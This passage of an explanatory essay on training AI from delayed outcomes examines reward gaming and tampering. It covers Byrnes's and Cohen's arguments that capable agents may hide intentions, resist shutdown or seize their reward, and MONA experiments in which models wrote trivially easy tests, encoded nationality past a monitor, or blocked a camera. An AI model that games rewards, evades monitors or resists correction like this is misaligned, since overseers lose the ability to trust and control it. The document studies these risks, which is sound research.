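|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | Within seconds | Suggest short, obvious code |
| Heart or thumbs-up | Soon after the reply | Flatter the user or hide a failure |
| Fewer dissatisfied replies | Often within an hour | Make a failure sound like a success |
| Code still in use weeks later | After weeks | Attempt only small, safe changes |

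A rating is probably the easiest of these signals to influence, because the model can change it with words alone. To get a click, the model has to offer something the user wants at that moment, but it doesn't have to work. Code that survives for weeks has usually had to run alongside other code and satisfy people who never saw the model's explanation of it, so persuasive wording has much less effect on whether it survives.

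Even so, bad code can survive because nobody uses it, and a programmer may delete good code when a project's plans change. The Keep Rate counts only changes that the agent proposed, so an agent that avoided every difficult edit could still have an excellent rate. Developers would also need to measure how much of the requested work the agent completed.

Slow signals are hard to train on. At one update every five hours, a reaction that takes three weeks arrives about 100 updates after the model wrote the code. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version of the model increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Han and colleagues also found that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, were harder to predict from individual replies. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher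 on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who give hearts may be more likely to return anyway.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano expects Cursor will then have to wait longer between updates. For now, code retention over several weeks is more practical as a check on released versions than as a training reward. Leaving it out of the reward also gives the model less opportunity to learn to game it.

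## Long-term outcomes and control of the reward signal

Code that stays in use for weeks is harder to fake than a click, and some researchers want AI systems to learn from outcomes that take months or years to appear. For example, a robot that repairs pumps might receive reward for each month a pump runs before it next breaks down. But a system that plans months ahead also has more opportunity to interfere with the measurement.

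### The case for rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the effects of their own actions. Language models typically learn from what the paper calls "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Suppose an unfamiliar way of sealing a pump lasts twice as long but looks wrong to mechanics. Training on their ratings would discourage it, while training on breakdown records would favour it.

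Silver and Sutton propose "grounded rewards", which come from the environment. A language tutor could be rewarded for exam results, and a system that designs materials for their measured strength. People's reports also count if they describe a consequence, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. An expert who only reads the recipe can only predict the taste.

Their main example of learning beyond human data is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result supports their claim about the limits of human data, but a proof checker is far more exact than most of the signals they list, which include profit, likes and hours of sleep.

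No single signal matches what every user wants, so they suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. In a simple version, the reward would be a weighted sum of measured signals,

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

and the user's feedback would change the weights. If someone asked to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user then complained of exhaustion, the weight on steps would fall. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

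Silver and Sutton expect this to bring some safety benefits. People could correct a bad reward gradually, and a system that noticed their distress could change its behaviour. They also concede that long periods of independent action leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They only outline the adaptive reward and report no experiment with it.

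### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future systems will learn mostly from experience but argues that this plan would not control them. He starts from the premise that a sufficiently capable system can game any of the proposed signals. For example, a system rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner. Experiments with simpler systems support the general point that policies exploit flawed measurements, but the examples of bribery and coercion concern systems that do not yet exist.

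Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights does not help if every available combination of signals rewards something dangerous when a system maximizes it. The user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and the system could raise it by pressuring the user. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system that understood people's distress would change its combination of signals as soon as it began to cause harm. This works only if the correction arrives before the harm becomes irreversible and the system can't suppress the distress signal. Silver adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

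Byrnes gives examples to support the claim about every combination but does not prove it. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any imperfect signal can be gamed, but not that the result would be catastrophic.

Another premise is that developers will not always be able to fix mistakes as they do now. At present they train a system, watch what it does, switch it off if necessary and change the reward, as Cursor did when Composer asked too many questions. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but he argues that a system will eventually plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hide its intentions until nobody can switch it off.

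A commenter on the essay argues that gaming would also limit capability. Research systems that wrote impressive papers with false results would be of little use, so developers might have to solve the problem before they could build anything so dangerous. Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which a person presses a reward button only after checking that a project has really succeeded, for example by waiting until the profits are in the bank. Developers could train a very useful system this way without solving the underlying problem, and the method would work until the system could seize the button. Byrnes therefore accepts that waiting for an outcome can prevent simpler kinds of gaming, but he does not think the button would work for research on AI alignment, where a wrong argument can convince people for years.

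Byrnes also argues that a system shaped almost entirely by reward would be indifferent to people and would cooperate only when it benefited from doing so. He does not say this of current language models, which acquire much of their behaviour from human writing. How far his premise applies to a future system therefore depends on how much of its behaviour still comes from human writing. Silver and Sutton expect to build on today's models but expect experience to outweigh human data.

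Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has a convincing plan for one. In his later essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language, so they can't just tell the system what they mean. Developers can partly avoid this problem by having a language model judge whether behaviour follows a written instruction. But learned judges have loopholes of their own, as the robot that opened the wrong drawer showed.

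### Why a distant reward can pay for tampering

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that follows it. If r₀ is the reward on the day of the action and γ is the discount factor, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each day in a 30-day period that a sensor reports that the pump is running. A proper repair lasts 20 days and earns 20 points without discounting. The robot could instead spend the first day connecting the sensor to a battery. It would earn nothing that day but 29 points afterwards, so training would favour tampering. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the repair earns more than tampering, 8.8 points to 8.6. If only the first day counts, the repair earns 1 point and tampering earns none.

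A longer period of observation therefore exposes repairs that soon fail, but it also gives the robot more to gain from an early step that corrupts all the later readings. A person's reports create the same incentive. If the owner reports on the pump once a month, the robot can gain by first persuading the owner that the pump doesn't need checking.

Evolution produced the exploit in Layzell's circuits without any planning. Planning matters when an exploit needs several steps that bring no reward on their own, because random trials rarely complete such a sequence.

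### An agent that experiments on its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with its reward signal even if the original measurement were perfect. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

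At first, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward might follow the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Because the camera supplies the reward, the reward will match the paper. From then on, the agent's only reason to act is to control what the camera sees, even if that does nothing to improve the world.

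A rough calculation shows why the agent would bother to test this. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%, and the test costs 0.6 points in lost work. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can earn 1 point instead of 0.6 at each of the next N steps. The expected gain is

0.01 × (1 − 0.6) × N = 0.004N,

which exceeds the cost when N is more than 150. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead would run the test, while one that plans ten steps ahead would not.

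The argument assumes that the agent learns how its actions affect its reward, plans rationally over a long period and can intervene in its own feedback. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in belief that rules out the camera hypothesis, and that it can test the hypothesis without risking much reward. The further conclusion that such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival also depends on the agent being able to gain enormous power and beat people in a direct conflict. Under these assumptions, the agent would keep using energy to protect the camera from every remaining threat, including people who might interfere.

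One objection is that training by reward doesn't necessarily produce a system whose goal is reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview about the paper, raises this question. Byrnes gives the example that many people avoid addictive drugs they know would feel rewarding, because they judge the plan to take them by what they value now. A robot that had learned to value working pumps might similarly reject a plan to connect the sensor to a battery. But if the robot ever tried connecting the battery during training, the reward would reinforce that action.

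Designers might also build an agent that violates one of the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss agents that plan only a short way ahead, imitate people, avoid risk or infer people's goals from their behaviour, and raise concerns about each approach. Their argument is formal and concerns an idealized agent. No experiment has tested its conclusion about human survival, but researchers have tested whether shorter planning prevents tampering in small tasks.

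### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of crediting an action with everything that follows it, the method uses

reward = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The robot that connects the sensor to a battery earns nothing on the first day and gets little approval if the overseer sees no good reason for the step. The 29 points it would collect later don't affect its decision to connect the sensor. The robot can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer.

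The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the first two, both methods received the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited early steps with later reward. These two comparisons therefore varied the time horizon of training while keeping the supervision fixed.

In the programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, without checking whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and earned a high reward for programs that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced better programs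 despite a lower measured reward. The researchers trained ten models with each method. They prompted the model to start as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, so the task does not show how often an ordinary coding model would write such easy tests.

In the loan task, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal nationality through its tone. For example, the model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. Changing only the nationality sharply lowered this model's score but not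 the MONA model's, whose decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still left it out. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third task used a small simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but it ended only if the camera detected the box falling in. The agent could block the camera's view with one box and then get both into the hole. The second point outweighed the step penalty if this took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimized far enough ahead learned to block the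 camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA generally earns less measured reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of this loss is desirable because it comes from not gaming the reward. But the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to discover this kind of strategy. Byrnes, who considers MONA too limiting, points out that the same creative long-term plans make a system both more capable and more dangerous.

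In the grid task, the approval came from the value of a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize further ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning distance at which the agent did the task and left the camera alone, but a developer with a real system might not know what that distance is.

MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the stored answer. A chatbot could still flatter its overseer, and an agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good. Farquhar and colleagues think better monitoring is enough for current systems, so they don't recommend the method for them. Their claim that future systems may need it is an argument rather than an experimental result, because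 it depends on those systems finding tricks that people can't detect.

### Judgment and observed outcomes

A further experiment with the loan task compared two sources of approval. In one version, a language model judged the rewritten application. In the other, a separate, frozen model made a loan decision from the rewritten application, and approval depended on whether that decision was correct. When approval was based on outcomes, the agent again made hidden references to nationality, because it learned to write in a tone that influenced the frozen model.

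Replacing judged text with an observed outcome therefore made gaming worse in this experiment. The outcome score rewarded accurate decisions regardless of how the model reached them, and nationality was the most accurate guide in the data. The judge gave no extra reward for a signal it couldn't see. The result applies to outcome measures that a model can satisfy by an unwanted method. A score that also tested whether nationality changed the decision might have avoided the problem.

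In the shopping experiments, by contrast, hindsight made advice more honest. The television's resolution did not depend on what the assistant said, so learning the outcome exposed a false claim. In the loan task, the agent's first step influenced the decision that supplied its reward. Hindsight is useful when the rater lacks a fact and the system can't affect how the fact reaches the rater, but it becomes risky when the system's earlier actions can make the report more favourable.

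Farquhar and colleagues discuss the hindsight work and regard sycophancy as a single-step problem. They would rather address it by helping overseers judge better, because feedback from outcomes could encourage multi-step gaming in much more capable systems. No experiment has compared the two approaches in such systems.

Some options fall between pure judgment and real outcomes. The overseer could run the plan in a simulator, which at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. The overseer could also ask better forecasters to predict the result, but this can reintroduce the problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick.

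A developer could also use past outcomes to train the overseer. For example, a mechanic who had studied the results of thousands of repairs would judge a new one better, and the reward for that repair would not depend on sensor readings taken afterward. But if robots had tampered with the readings from earlier repairs, the mechanic would have learned from false records.

### Do more capable agents game more?

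Both Byrnes's argument and the case for MONA depend on what happens as systems become more capable. The early evidence comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards. The rewards all came from simulated outcomes.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
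|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID response | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID response | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
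| Riverraid video game | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes |

In one traffic task, smaller networks let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many other cars no longer had to slow down, but average commuting time also rose because the stopped car never finished its journey. Developers who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

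Finer control of the car's acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy stayed about the same. Under the smooth-movement reward, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not. With the penalty for shooting, by contrast, better players survived longer and scored more points. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only if the patient cares more about cost than about health.

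More recent results are also mixed. In the MONA grid task, optimizing further ahead made tampering more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared language models and found more specification gaming after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

These results are compatible. Pan and colleagues kept each flawed reward fixed and varied the agent's ability to exploit it, whereas companies change their training along with their models and may train specifically against cheating, so a capable model can have a low rate of cheating. A low rate doesn't show whether the model would also avoid an exploit that its testers hadn't thought of. To measure the effect of capability, researchers would have to train language models of several sizes on the same flawed long-term reward, then check the true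 outcome with a sensor that none of the models could tamper with.
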